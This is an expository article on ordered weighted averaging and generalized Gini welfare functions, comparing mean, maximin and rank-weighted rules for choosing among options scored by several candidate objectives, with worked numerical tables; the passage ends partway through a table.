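# Ordered weighted averaging and rank-dependent weights across candidate objectives

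## Choosing between options when there are several candidate objectives

Ordered weighted averaging combines several scores into one number by sorting them, multiplying each by a weight assigned to its position in the sorted list, and adding the results. Yager (1988) introduced it in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking* for decisions that involve several criteria. He placed it between requiring an option to satisfy every criterion and requiring it to satisfy at least one. Economists use close relatives of the method to judge how well a society does when its members fare unequally, and decision theorists use others to describe caution about risk. In all these settings, people have to choose between options that can score well by one standard and badly by another.

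A *candidate objective* is one of several functions that score the same options. The scores are *utilities*, numbers that rise with how good a result is for some person or by some standard. Suppose that three candidate objectives, A, B and C, give three options these scores:

| Option | A | B | C | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 8 | 0 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 | 4 |
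| Z | 5 | 9 | 3 | 5.67 | 3 |

Sometimes a table like this settles the choice by itself. One option *Pareto-dominates* another when it scores at least as high under every objective and higher under at least one. Y and Z would both dominate a fourth option with the scores (5, 4, 3), so it could be eliminated. None of X, Y and Z dominates another, which is the usual situation. X beats Y under A and B but loses under C. Z beats X under B and C but loses under A. Y and Z tie under A, and each scores higher under one of the other two objectives. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) explain in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that lists of scores give only a partial ordering, and that completing it takes further information about priorities.

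X is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no available option dominates it, even though it scores zero under objective C, so passing the dominance test does little to recommend an option. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that Pareto-optimality contains no notion of fairness. He adds that the number of Pareto-optimal solutions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, while an autonomous system can carry out only one of them.

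### What goes wrong with the mean and with the minimum

The mean rule selects X, which averages 6, compared with 5.67 for Z and 4.33 for Y. The mean depends only on the total, so an option with the scores (6, 6, 6) would tie with X. If C is a person, treating those two options as equal is hard to accept. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) make this complaint in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* about automated systems that serve many users. Designers generally have such a system maximize the sum or average of the users' utilities, and the efficient solution may sacrifice some users.

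*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. It selects Y, whose minimum of 4 beats the 3 of Z and the 0 of X. Choosing Y over Z leaves A's score unchanged, raises C's from 3 to 4, and lowers B's from 9 to 4. Under maximin, any loss to B would be acceptable as long as the lowest score rose. Weng gives a more extreme example, in which maximin ranks a list of ones, (1, 1, …, 1), above (0, 100, …, 100), however many hundreds the second list contains. He concedes that this "may be debatable", which understates the problem.

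Maximin's second fault is that it can fail to prefer an option that Pareto-dominates another. An option with the scores (9, 9, 4) dominates Y, but both have a minimum of 4, so maximin leaves the choice between them open. *Original position arguments: an axiomatic characterization* traces this objection to the economist Amartya Sen, who raised it in 1970 against the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges social arrangements by the position of the worst-off. The standard repair is to break ties by the second-lowest score, then by the third-lowest, and so on. This resolves the ties but not the first fault, because Y still beats Z.

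Z comes second by both the mean and the minimum, so neither rule selects it, even though many people would probably choose it if A, B and C were their friends.

### Three people, or three guesses

So far the table has had no story attached, and there are two quite different stories that fit it.

In the stakeholder reading, A, B and C are *stakeholders*, people or groups who all exist at once and whose utilities are the entries in the list of scores. Choosing X gives A 10, B 8 and C 0. Weng's example is a controller for the traffic lights at a junction, where each lane of cars is a stakeholder with its own waiting time. Because every lane is real, a low average wait does little for the drivers in a lane that hardly moves.

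In the hypothesis reading, there is a single true objective, but the agent does not know what it is. A, B and C are *value hypotheses*, or guesses at that objective, and at most one is true. The agent assigns each a *credence*, the probability that it is true, such as 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. If the agent chooses X, the true value of the outcome is 10 with probability 0.6, 8 with probability 0.3 or 0 with probability 0.1. These are alternative values of one outcome rather than amounts that different people receive.

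The usual rule for such a case is to maximize *expected value*, the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability. X has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.4, compared with 6.0 for Z and 4.6 for Y. Maximin still selects Y. Choosing Y gives up nearly half the expected value of X in case a guess that the agent thinks is probably wrong turns out to be right.

Much of the recent work on both readings comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state of the agent's surroundings. A *policy* is a rule that fixes the agent's action, or the probabilities of several actions, in every state. The *return* is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance,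 a reward of 1 at each of three steps gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Since chance affects most runs, researchers compare policies by their expected return. In the table, X, Y and Z can then stand for policies, A, B and C for reward functions, and each entry for the expected return of one policy under one reward function.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives a small example of the hypothesis reading, in which one candidate objective is correct and the agent doesn't know which. An agent on a grid can go north to collect money, which earns a reward of 10 under a banker's reward function, or south to pick up a stethoscope, which earns a reward of 1 under a doctor's. The agent can find out which function is correct by walking to its father's or mother's square and asking, with a penalty of 0.1 per turn. Until then, its credence in each function is 1/2. The agent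 doesn't need to be fair to the banker and the doctor, because only one career is right.

In realistic cases, the candidate objectives come from data. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, consider an agent that infers a reward function from demonstrations. Infinitely many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, so the agent ends up with a probability distribution over them. Brown and his co-authors criticize two extreme ways of choosing a policy. A policy that maximizes expected return can be too aggressive, with results that vary widely, which is a serious problem in medicine or driving. A policy that guards against the worst reward function can be too cautious to be useful: a robot avoids red flooring because it might be lava, or a car never merges onto a busy highway. They also think the right amount of caution depends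 on the task. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, but an unfamiliar floor pattern poses much less risk to a vacuuming robot.

### Why the same complaint has two sources

Maximin is criticized as extreme in both readings. The economist John Harsanyi made both criticisms in a single article, and his examples suggest that maximin does not make the same mistake in each reading.

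In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) considers maximin under uncertainty. He imagines someone in New York who must choose between a dull, badly paid job in the city and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of accepting the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however good the Chicago job is. Harsanyi objects that maximin makes behavior depend wholly on an unfavorable possibility, regardless of its probability. The same problem arises when maximin is applied to the table, because it would still select Y because of C even if the credence in C fell from 0.1 to one in a million.

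Harsanyi imagines a doctor with one dose of an antibiotic and two patients who are critically ill with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Under Rawls's difference principle, the doctor should give the dose to the patient with cancer, since he is worse off. Harsanyi thinks that, by common sense, the doctor should give it to the other patient, who would benefit far more.

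The story of the two patients involves no probabilities. The complaint there is about the size of the benefits, and Rawls answered such complaints by arguing that favoring one person because the resources would do more good in his hands treats the other as a mere means. Harsanyi thought this was a forced reading of Kant, from whom Rawls took the idea, and he may well be right. But Rawls's answer is at least available for the patients, while it can't be used for the flight, because an unlikely crash is not a person whom anyone could treat as a means. So an argument for giving extra weight to the worst-off patient may not support giving extra weight to the worst outcome of a journey.

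### Weighting by identity and weighting by rank

The credences 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 belong to named objectives. A's score gets the weight 0.6 whether it is the best of the three scores or the worst. This is weighting by identity. Rank weights belong to positions in the sorted list instead, so that an objective's weight depends on how its score compares with the others. To see the difference, take the same three numbers and give 0.6 to the lowest score, 0.3 to the middle one and 0.1 to the highest:

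| Option | Scores, worst first | Weighted by identity | Weighted by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 8, 10 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| Y | 4, 4, 5 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Z | 3, 5, 9 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Z ranks first here for the first time. If we swap X's scores under A and C, so that X scores (0, 8, 10), its identity-weighted total drops from 8.4 to 3.4 because the heavy weight on A now applies to a zero, but its rank-weighted total stays the same.

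Rank weights need not favor the lowest score. Llamazares, in *An analysis of some functions that generalizes weighted means and OWA operators*, gives the example of four sensors measuring the same physical quantity, which return 10, 5, 6 and 4. An engineer who trusts some sensors more than others might weight the readings 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order, and get 7.6. An engineer who worries that any one of the sensors may be broken might drop the highest and lowest readings and average the rest, which gives 5.5. The first engineer's weights depend on which sensor a reading comes from, while the second's depend only on how the reading ranks among the four.

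Ordered weighted averaging ignores which source each score came from, so it treats all the sources as equally reliable, as Torra (1997) points out in *The Weighted OWA Operator*. This is desirable when the sources are stakeholders with equal claims, because a rule whose result changed when two people swapped places would favor one over the other. It seems like a mistake when the sources are value hypotheses, since pure rank weights discard the agent's conclusion that A is six times as probable as C. Any rank-based rule for uncertain values will have to bring the credences back in somehow.

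### Whether one formula can serve both readings

There is a reasonable case for expecting a single formula to work for both decisions under uncertainty and decisions with several criteria. *Relating decision under uncertainty and multicriteria decision making models* describes a striking similarity between the two problems that extends to their basic postulates. Under the sure-thing principle, a standard requirement on choice under uncertainty, if two options have the same result in some state of the world, that result should not affect the choice between them. The corresponding requirement for decisions with several criteria is preferential independence, under which a criterion on which two options score equally should not affect the choice between them.

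Y and Z both score 5 under A. The mean puts Z ahead by the same margin whatever this shared score is. The rank weights above put Z ahead by 4.2 to 4.1, but lowering the shared score to 4 puts Y ahead by 4.0 to 3.9, even though both options lose the same amount under A. Someone concerned with fairness can defend this reversal by saying that A's position affects how unequal the result is. It is less obvious how an agent that is merely unsure of its objective could defend it.

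Couceiro, Dubois and colleagues (2012), in *Decision-making with Sugeno integrals*, also find the mathematics of the two problems very similar, because criteria, voters and states of the world play the same role in the formulas, and importance weights replace probabilities. But they warn that the underlying assumptions differ. Ordinary decisions under uncertainty use one utility function throughout, so every result is already on a common scale. Each criterion has its own scale, so someone has to supply a common one. Value hypotheses resemble criteria more than ordinary uncertainty here, since the agent is unsure of the utility function itself.

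The choice of scale can decide the outcome. Adding 6 to every score under C changes 0, 4 and 3 to 6, 10 and 9. Each option's mean rises by 2, so the ranking by mean stays the same. But the minimums become 6 for X, 4 for Y and 5 for Z, which reverses the maximin ranking. Rules that sort scores need *level comparability*, the assumption that a score under one objective can be higher or lower than a score under another. That assumption may be tolerable when comparing two people who are both hungry, but it needs an argument when comparing two theories of what is worth wanting.

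The same rank weights can be applied to scores for different people or to scores under different guesses about the right objective, so the arithmetic cannot settle whether one formula suits both. The formula suits both only if the reason for giving the lowest score more weight applies to both, and the reasons economists have offered are mostly about people.

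## Ordered weighted averaging: from the mean to the minimum

Yager's original problem concerned criteria rather than people. Someone looking for a flat that is cheap, quiet and close to work can score each flat from 0 to 1 on each criterion. If the flat has to satisfy all three criteria, its overall score should be the minimum of the three scores, since a single failure rules it out. If satisfying any one criterion is enough, its overall score should be the maximum. Most people want something between the two, such as a flat that satisfies most of the criteria.

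Yager introduced ordered weighted averaging to fill that gap. In his definition, as restated by Emrouznejad and Marra (2014) in *Ordered Weighted Averaging Operators 1988–2014*, the weights add up to 1 and the first weight goes to the best score. Other authors, including Fodor, Marichal and Roubens in *Characterization of the ordered weighted averaging operators*, put the worst score first. The difference is only notational, but it can easily cause confusion because weights that decrease along the list express optimism in Yager's notation and caution in the other.

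From here on, the worst score comes first. If the sorted scores are s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ, and the weights w₁, …, wₙ are non-negative and add up to 1, then

OWA = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

With the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the three options from the earlier table come out as follows:

| Option | Scores, worst first | Calculation | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 8, 10 | (5×0 + 3×8 + 1×10)/9 | 3.78 |
| Y | 4, 4, 5 | (5×4 + 3×4 + 1×5)/9 | 4.11 |
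| Z | 3, 5, 9 | (5×3 + 3×5 + 1×9)/9 | 4.33 |

Z wins, although the mean selects X and the minimum selects Y. So a rule between the two extremes can select an option that neither extreme selects.

### Familiar rules as special cases

Many standard rules are ordered weighted averages with particular weights:

| Rule | Weights, worst first | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
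| Average of the worst two | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Median | 0, 1, 0 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Hurwicz, α = 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Maximum | 0, 0, 1 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The average of the worst k scores gives each of the k lowest positions the weight 1/k and the rest nothing. It equals the minimum when k = 1 and the mean when k = n. When the scores belong to equally likely cases, it is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which financiers use to measure exposure to bad outcomes. The three-way tie in the table is a coincidence, but it shows how much this average leaves out, including X's 10 and Z's 9.

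The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving the worst score a weight of α, the best score the remaining 1 − α, and the scores in between no weight. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reports an argument for ignoring the intermediate scores. Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow considered choice under complete ignorance, where the agent has no probabilities for the possible states of the world. They required that deleting a duplicate state not change the choice. A state is a duplicate if every option does exactly as well in it as in some other state. Together with three other axioms and some regularity conditions, this requirement implies that the choice depends only on each option's best and worst results.

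The mean violates the requirement. In Denœux's example, an investor compares stocks under three economic scenarios, and one stock has the highest average payoff, 41 against 40.3 for the runner-up. The investor then splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, which doesn't affect the payoffs. Because the first scenario now counts twice, the leading stock's average falls to 36.25 and the runner-up's rises to 42.5, so the investor switches stocks.

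The argument works well against equal weights for states of the world. It also applies to an agent that gives equal weights to its value hypotheses, since the agent could split one hypothesis into two that agree on every option. The argument is weak for stakeholders, because two people with identical scores are still two people, and a rule that stopped counting one of them would need a defense.

### Orness

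To place a rule on the range from minimum to maximum, Yager introduced a number called *orness*, because the maximum corresponds to "or". Give the lowest position the value 0, the highest the value 1, and space the others evenly between them. Orness is the weighted average of these values:

orness = [0×w₁ + 1×w₂ + 2×w₃ + … + (n−1)×wₙ] / (n−1).

The minimum has an orness of 0, the mean 1/2 and the maximum 1. For the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the orness is (0 + 3/9 + 2/9)/2 = 5/18, or about 0.28, which is a little under halfway from the mean to the minimum.

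Denœux calls the same quantity the degree of optimism, and suggests reading each weight as the probability that the outcome in that position will happen. On this reading, the agent in the example expects the worst outcome with probability 5/9, whichever option it takes. These probabilities are odd because they change with the agent's choice. B's score has probability 3/9 if the agent chooses X, where it is the middle score, but 1/9 if the agent chooses Z, where it is the highest. The weights therefore can't describe the beliefs of an agent with settled credences in its hypotheses, though they might describe its caution.

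Orness is also a very incomplete summary of a rule. It is the value the rule gives to one evenly spaced list of scores, here 0, 1/2 and 1, so two rules with the same orness agree on that list but may disagree on others. In the table above, the mean, the median and the even Hurwicz mix all have an orness of 1/2, but the Hurwicz mix selects Z and the other two select X.

Cautious rules with the same orness can also produce different winners. Bortot, Marques Pereira and Stamatopoulou, in *Maximum Entropy Ordered Weighted Averaging in the binomial decomposition framework*, describe how to change three or more weights without changing the orness, by moving weight from two outer positions to one between them or the reverse. If we take 2/27 from each end of the example's weights and add 4/27 to the middle, we get 13/27, 13/27 and 1/27. The orness is still 5/18, and no position outweighs a worse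 one. But X now scores 4.22, Z 4.19 and Y 4.04, so X wins despite its zero. With n objectives, fixing the orness leaves n − 2 of the weights free, so orness constrains the weights less as the number of objectives grows.

### How to choose the weights

Yager's first method translates a word such as "most" into weights. A *quantifier* is a function Q that rises from Q(0) = 0 to Q(1) = 1, where Q(r) is how satisfactory an option is if it satisfies a share r of the criteria. *Elliptical Distributions-Based Weights-Determining Method for OWA Operators* (Sha, Xu and Yin, 2018) gives the standard cases. For "all", Q stays at 0 until r reaches 1, which produces the minimum. For "there exists", Q jumps to 1 as soon as r is above 0, which produces the maximum. Setting Q(r) = r produces the mean.

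The best score gets the weight Q(1/n), the second-best gets Q(2/n) − Q(1/n), and so on down the list. One way to model "most" is Q(r) = r². With three criteria, the weights are then 1/9 for the best score, 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9 for the middle one and 1 − 4/9 = 5/9 for the worst, which are the example's weights. From best to worst, the same function gives 1/4 and 3/4 for two criteria, and 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16 for four. The main advantage of a quantifier is that it applies one attitude to lists of any length, which a designer needs if the number of users can change. The orness still changes somewhat with the number of criteria. For Q(r) = r² it is 1/4 with two criteria and 5/18 with three, and it approaches the area under the curve, 1/3, as criteria are added.

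With a quantifier, the designer still has to decide that "most" means r² rather than, say, r³. O'Hagan introduced the maximum-entropy method, in which the designer specifies only an orness. The method picks the most even weights with that orness, measuring evenness by the weights' *entropy*, −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ, which is greatest when they are all equal. Bortot and her co-authors show that the resulting weights form a geometric sequence, in which each weight is the same multiple of the one before it.

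For three objectives and an orness of 5/18, we can write the weights in the proportions 1 : q : q². The orness condition becomes 13q² + 4q − 5 = 0, so q is about 0.485 and the weights are about 0.581, 0.282 and 0.137. Z again scores highest, with 4.38 to Y's 4.14 and X's 3.62. The weights 13/27, 13/27 and 1/27, under which X won, are less even, so they are rejected. *On stability of maximal entropy OWA operator weights* (2022) proves that the solution is unique and changes continuously with the orness, so a slight change in orness cannot produce a very different set of weights.

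The entropy criterion determines the weights only after someone has chosen the orness. Few people have an opinion about whether their orness should be 0.28 or 0.35, so elicitation methods work backward from the opinions people do have about particular options.

Suppose someone chooses Z over X and Y. If she decides by an ordered weighted average, Z's total must be at least as high as the other two. The comparison with X requires w₁ ≥ w₂ + w₃/3, so she must give the lowest score enough weight, while the comparison with Y requires w₁ ≤ w₂ + 4w₃, which limits how much weight she can give it. Her choice confines the weights to the region between these two lines, and further choices would shrink it.

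*A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (Baak, Goerigk and Hartisch, 2022) builds on this idea with a method that needs only a record of past decisions. In its example, a decision maker must buy three of four items, whose costs depend on which of three scenarios occurs. Listed from worst scenario to best, the costs of the four possible purchases are (21, 15, 14), (20, 16, 11), (19, 17, 13) and (18, 18, 13). The decision maker chooses the first, even though it has the highest worst-case cost. Comparing it with the second gives w₁ − w₂ + 3w₃ ≤ 0. A cautious person's weights never increase from the worst position to the best, so w₁ − w₂ cannot be negative, and the inequality holds only if w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = 0. This one choice therefore determines the weights exactly as 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

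Baak and his co-authors designed the example to give this neat result. A real choice usually leaves a region of possible weights, and people contradict themselves, so no one set of weights explains all their choices. The method then selects the weights closest to all the regions together. In numerical experiments where the true weights were known, it compared well with asking for judgments on pairs of options, particularly when the choices were inconsistent.

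Such a method recovers the attitude of whoever made the choices. That is the right target for a purchasing department, but it is less obviously right for a system that allocates benefits among strangers, since the past decisions may have been unfair to them.

### What every ordered weighted average has in common

Some properties hold whatever the weights are. The rule is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping two objectives' scores does not change the result, because sorting discards the labels. It is *idempotent*, so if every score is 7, the result is 7, because the weights add up to 1. It is *monotone*, meaning that raising a score never lowers the result, because each entry in the sorted list stays the same or goes up and no weight is negative.

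If every weight is positive, monotonicity is strict, so an option that Pareto-dominates another always scores higher. This removes maximin's indifference between (9, 9, 4) and Y, which now score 6.22 and 4.11.

The ranking of options also stays the same if we rescale all the scores in the same way. If we multiply every score by the same positive number r and add the same number t, the scores stay in the same order and each option's result changes from v to rv + t. But the ranking can change if we rescale the scores under only one objective. Adding 6 to the scores under C alone, which reversed the maximin ranking, also puts X ahead of Z here, by 7.11 to 6.78. Baak and his co-authors therefore require commensurate scores before anyone applies the rule.

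Ordered weighted averages generally lack *decomposability*, the property that replacing each score in a group with the group's own average leaves the overall result unchanged. For example, X's two lowest scores, 0 and 8, average 2 under the two-score weights 3/4 and 1/4. Replacing both with 2 gives (2, 2, 10), which scores 2.89, while X itself scores 3.78. So a government measuring national welfare this way would need to know where each resident ranks nationally, and could not simply combine a single figure from each region.

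Fodor and his co-authors prove that each of two sets of properties singles out ordered weighted averages from all other rules. One set consists of symmetry, monotonicity, idempotence and additivity for sorted lists. This last property means that if two lists are both in increasing order, the result for their sum is the sum of their results.

Z's scores show why this pins down the formula. The sorted list (3, 5, 9) is a stack of layers:

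(3, 5, 9) = 3×(1, 1, 1) + 2×(0, 1, 1) + 4×(0, 0, 1).

All three layers are in increasing order, so additivity lets us value them separately. Idempotence makes (1, 1, 1) worth 1. If (0, 1, 1) is worth a and (0, 0, 1) is worth b, then Z is worth 3 + 2a + 4b, or 3(1 − a) + 5(a − b) + 9b. This is an ordered weighted average with weights 1 − a, a − b and b, none of which can be negative because of monotonicity. In the example, a is 4/9 and b is 1/9, so Z gets 3 + 8/9 + 4/9 = 4.33, as before. Valuing Z by layers also makes the rule a special case of the Choquet integral, an average that gives weights to sets of objectives. Here a set's weight depends only on its size.

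The other characterization replaces idempotence and additivity with stability under common rescaling and a condition called *ordered linkage*. For example, suppose the sorted scores are 0, 4, 8 and 16. Averaging each neighboring pair with the weights 3/4 and 1/4 gives 1, 5 and 10, and applying the three-score weights to these results gives 3.33. Applying the three-score weights to each neighboring triple first, then averaging the two results with the weights 3/4 and 1/4, also gives 3.33. Ordered linkage requires both orders of averaging to give the same result for every list. The condition is mathematically convenient, but it is hard to see why anyone who cared about fairness or caution would insist on it.

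The additivity condition is easier to judge. It implies that, if the ranking stays the same, the value of an improvement depends on the recipient's rank and not on how far behind the recipient is. Someone who rejects this implication should look for a different kind of rule.

### Power means and soft minimums

Two other families run from the mean to the minimum. The *power mean* of positive scores is the p-th root of the average of their p-th powers. It is the ordinary mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. A *soft minimum* is −(1/β) ln of the average of e^(−β×score). It approaches the mean as β goes to 0 and the minimum as β grows. Both are *quasi-arithmetic means*, which transform each score with some function f, average the results and then undo the transformation. They give low scores more influence without sorting, because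 f is steeper at low scores.

The families part ways over a choice between helping the person at the bottom a little and helping the person in the middle more. Suppose that a program can raise the lowest of three scores by 1 or the middle score by 2. The table uses the weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the harmonic mean, and a soft minimum with β = 0.1:

| Start | Change | Result | OWA | Harmonic mean | Soft minimum |
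|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 20 | Lowest +1 | 11, 11, 20 | 12.00 | 12.94 | 13.20 |
| 10, 11, 20 | Middle +2 | 10, 13, 20 | 12.11 | 13.22 | 13.53 |
| 2, 11, 20 | Lowest +1 | 3, 11, 20 | 7.56 | 6.33 | 9.09 |
| 2, 11, 20 | Middle +2 | 2, 13, 20 | 7.67 | 4.79 | 8.94 |

When the lowest score is 10, all three rules favor the person in the middle. When it is 2, the harmonic mean and the soft minimum favor the person at the bottom instead. The ordered weighted average still favors the person in the middle by the same margin, 1/9, because it gives the bottom person's gain of 1 a weight of 5/9 and the middle person's gain of 2 a weight of 3/9, however wide the gap between them is.

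If a score of 2 means near-starvation, most people would side with the harmonic mean. A defender of rank weights can reply that the scores are supposed to be utilities. If going from 2 to 3 matters more than going from 10 to 11, the scale should already reflect that, and correcting for it again in the averaging would count it twice. This reply is fair when someone has measured the utilities that carefully, but weaker when the scores are something like income or waiting time.

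Rank weights have a similar weakness near ties. If two people score 5.0 and 5.1, a small gain for the first gets a weight of 5/9 and the same gain for the second gets 3/9, although they are almost equally well off. A soft minimum would give them almost equal weight.

Unlike rank weights, however, rules that respond to the size of scores depend on the scale. If we add 100 to every score in the last two rows of the table, the harmonic mean switches back to helping the middle, so it makes sense only if zero has a real meaning. Adding 100 doesn't change the soft minimum's choice, but dividing every score by ten reverses it unless we adjust β to match. This matters a lot for reward functions because their zero and unit are often arbitrary.

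Fodor and his co-authors cite an earlier result by Marichal and Roubens that the minimum, the maximum and the mean are the only symmetric, continuous and decomposable rules that are stable under common rescaling. A rule is decomposable if replacing each value in a group with the group's aggregate leaves the overall result unchanged. Quasi-arithmetic means are decomposable, so any that lies strictly between the mean and the minimum must be sensitive to the scale. Ordered weighted averages are stable under common rescaling but, apart from the minimum, the maximum and the mean, they are not decomposable.

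A rule can also combine both devices by transforming the scores, applying rank weights and then undoing the transformation. Fodor and his co-authors call these rules quasi-OWA operators. With reciprocals as the transformation and weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, such a rule favours helping the lowest person even when the starting scores are 10, 11 and 20, because that option comes to 11.58 and the alternative to 11.53. Neither the harmonic mean nor the rank weights alone would favour it, so a designer who combines them may get a more cautious rule than either setting suggests.

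## Generalized Gini welfare: rank weights as fairness among people

The weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 came from a formula for the word "most", but economists had reached them differently. They are implicit in the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality.

The Gini index is the average gap in utility between two people picked at random, divided by twice the mean utility. The same person can be picked twice. In X, A has 10, B has 8 and C has 0, so the gaps are 2, 8 and 10. Each gap comes up in two of the nine possible draws, and the other three draws pick the same person twice, so the average gap is 40/9, or about 4.44. The mean is 6, so the index is 4.44/12, or about 0.37. The index is zero when everyone has the same utility.

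An inequality index cannot rank options alone, because it is also zero when everyone is equally miserable. The welfare function behind it is the mean multiplied by one minus the index, which equals the mean minus half the average gap. For X this is 6 − 2.22 = 3.78, the same as its ordered weighted average. The match is exact for any three sorted scores. The gaps add up to 2s₃ − 2s₁, since s₂ cancels out, so half the average gap is (2s₃ − 2s₁)/9. Subtracting this from the mean, (3s₁ + 3s₂ + 3s₃)/9, leaves

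(5s₁ + 3s₂ + s₃)/9.

For n people, the same calculation gives as weights the odd numbers from 2n − 1 for the worst-off person down to 1 for the best-off, each divided by n². Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, considered this sequence arbitrary and allowed any weights that never increase from the worst-off position to the best-off. The resulting rules are called *generalized Gini welfare functions*.

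Some authors use the Gini name for the weights 3, 2 and 1 instead. *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings* (Do and Usunier, 2022) does this for recommender systems that divide a fixed amount of exposure among items. When the total is fixed, both sets of weights produce the same ranking, because doubling 3, 2 and 1 and subtracting 1 from each gives 5, 3 and 1. When totals differ, the rankings can differ too. Y beats X by 37 to 34 under 5:3:1, but X beats Y by 26 to 25 under 3:2:1.

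### Weymark's axioms

Weymark derived his family from conditions on how a society should rank distributions of income or utility. Most of these conditions are common in welfare economics. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, states them formally, and in plain words they are:

| Axiom | Requirement | Example of what it rules out |
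|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The ranking covers every pair of distributions and is transitive. | Pareto dominance alone, which cannot compare X with Y |
| Continuity | A small enough change in utilities never reverses a strict preference. | Maximin with ties broken by the next-lowest score |
| Strong Pareto | Raising someone's utility without lowering anyone else's is an improvement. | Minimizing the Gini index, which puts (4, 4, 4) above (4, 4, 5) |
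| Anonymity | Swapping two people's utilities makes no difference. | Weights attached to names, such as 0.6 for A |
| Pigou–Dalton transfer | Moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without widening the gap between them, never makes things worse. | The median, which falls from 8 to 7 if B gives C one unit in X |

Continuity is the least obvious of these. Maximin with tie-breaking ranks (4.01, 4.01, 4.01) above (4, 9, 9), and would still do so if we replaced 4.01 with 4.0001 or any other number above 4. At exactly 4, the ranking flips. Someone who accepts continuity thinks that a small enough gain to the worst-off person cannot outweigh gains of 5 to two other people.

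The distinctive axiom is *weak independence of income source*. Suppose people receive wages and dividends, and two possible wage distributions and the dividend distribution all put people in the same order from poorest to richest. If a society prefers one wage distribution to the other, adding the dividends to both must not change its preference. The harmonic mean fails this test because adding the same amount to everyone's score can reverse its ranking of two distributions.

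The axiom is "weak" because it applies only when people are in the same order in all the distributions involved. Without that restriction, the mean would be the only welfare function left. For example, anonymity makes (10, 8, 0) and (0, 8, 10) equally good. If we could add (0, 8, 10) to both, then (10, 16, 10) and (0, 16, 20) would have to be equally good, which no one who cares about inequality can accept.

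Each part of the formula comes from one or two of the axioms. Anonymity lets us sort the scores. Weak independence and continuity imply that the value of a sorted list is a weighted sum. Strong Pareto makes every weight positive, and the transfer axiom prevents the weights from increasing toward the better-off. Many later authors allow weights of zero, so the formula also covers the minimum and the average of the worst k scores.

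All this assumes that one number describes each person's situation. *Multidimensional generalized Gini indices* (Gajdos and Weymark, 2005) extends the axioms to people who have several attributes, such as income and health. With an added separability assumption, the ranking comes from applying rank weights to each attribute across the population and then combining the results. The ranking therefore does not depend on whether the poorest person is also the sickest, which seems a serious omission.

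### Why falling weights reward a transfer

In X, moving one unit from A, the best-off, to C, the worst-off, gives (9, 8, 1). C's gain has a weight of 5/9 and A's loss a weight of 1/9, so welfare rises by 4/9, from 3.78 to 4.22. Moving the unit from B instead would raise welfare by only 2/9, because B's loss has a weight of 3/9. In general, a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one that leaves everyone's rank unchanged adds the difference between their weights for each unit moved. Every such transfer therefore raises welfare if the weights fall at each step from worst-off to best-off, and leaves it unchanged if the weights are equal.

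A larger transfer may change people's positions partway through. If A gives C five units, the first two bring A down to B's level and add 4/9 each. After that A is in the middle position, so each of the remaining three units adds only 2/9. The total gain is 14/9, which raises welfare from 34/9 for X to 48/9 for (5, 8, 5).

The weights also determine how much loss is acceptable in a transfer. Moving a unit from A to C is an improvement as long as more than a fifth of it arrives. From B to C, more than three-fifths must arrive. To find out what weights people would accept, it is probably better to ask them about such losses than about the weights directly.

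### The lowest of all weighted sums

The same welfare function has a definition that does not mention sorting. Take the three weights, assign them to A, B and C in every possible way, and calculate the weighted sum each time. For X there are six assignments:

| Weight on A (10) | Weight on B (8) | Weight on C (0) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 74/9 |
| 3/9 | 5/9 | 1/9 | 70/9 |
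| 5/9 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 58/9 |
| 1/9 | 5/9 | 3/9 | 50/9 |
| 3/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 38/9 |
| 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | 34/9 |

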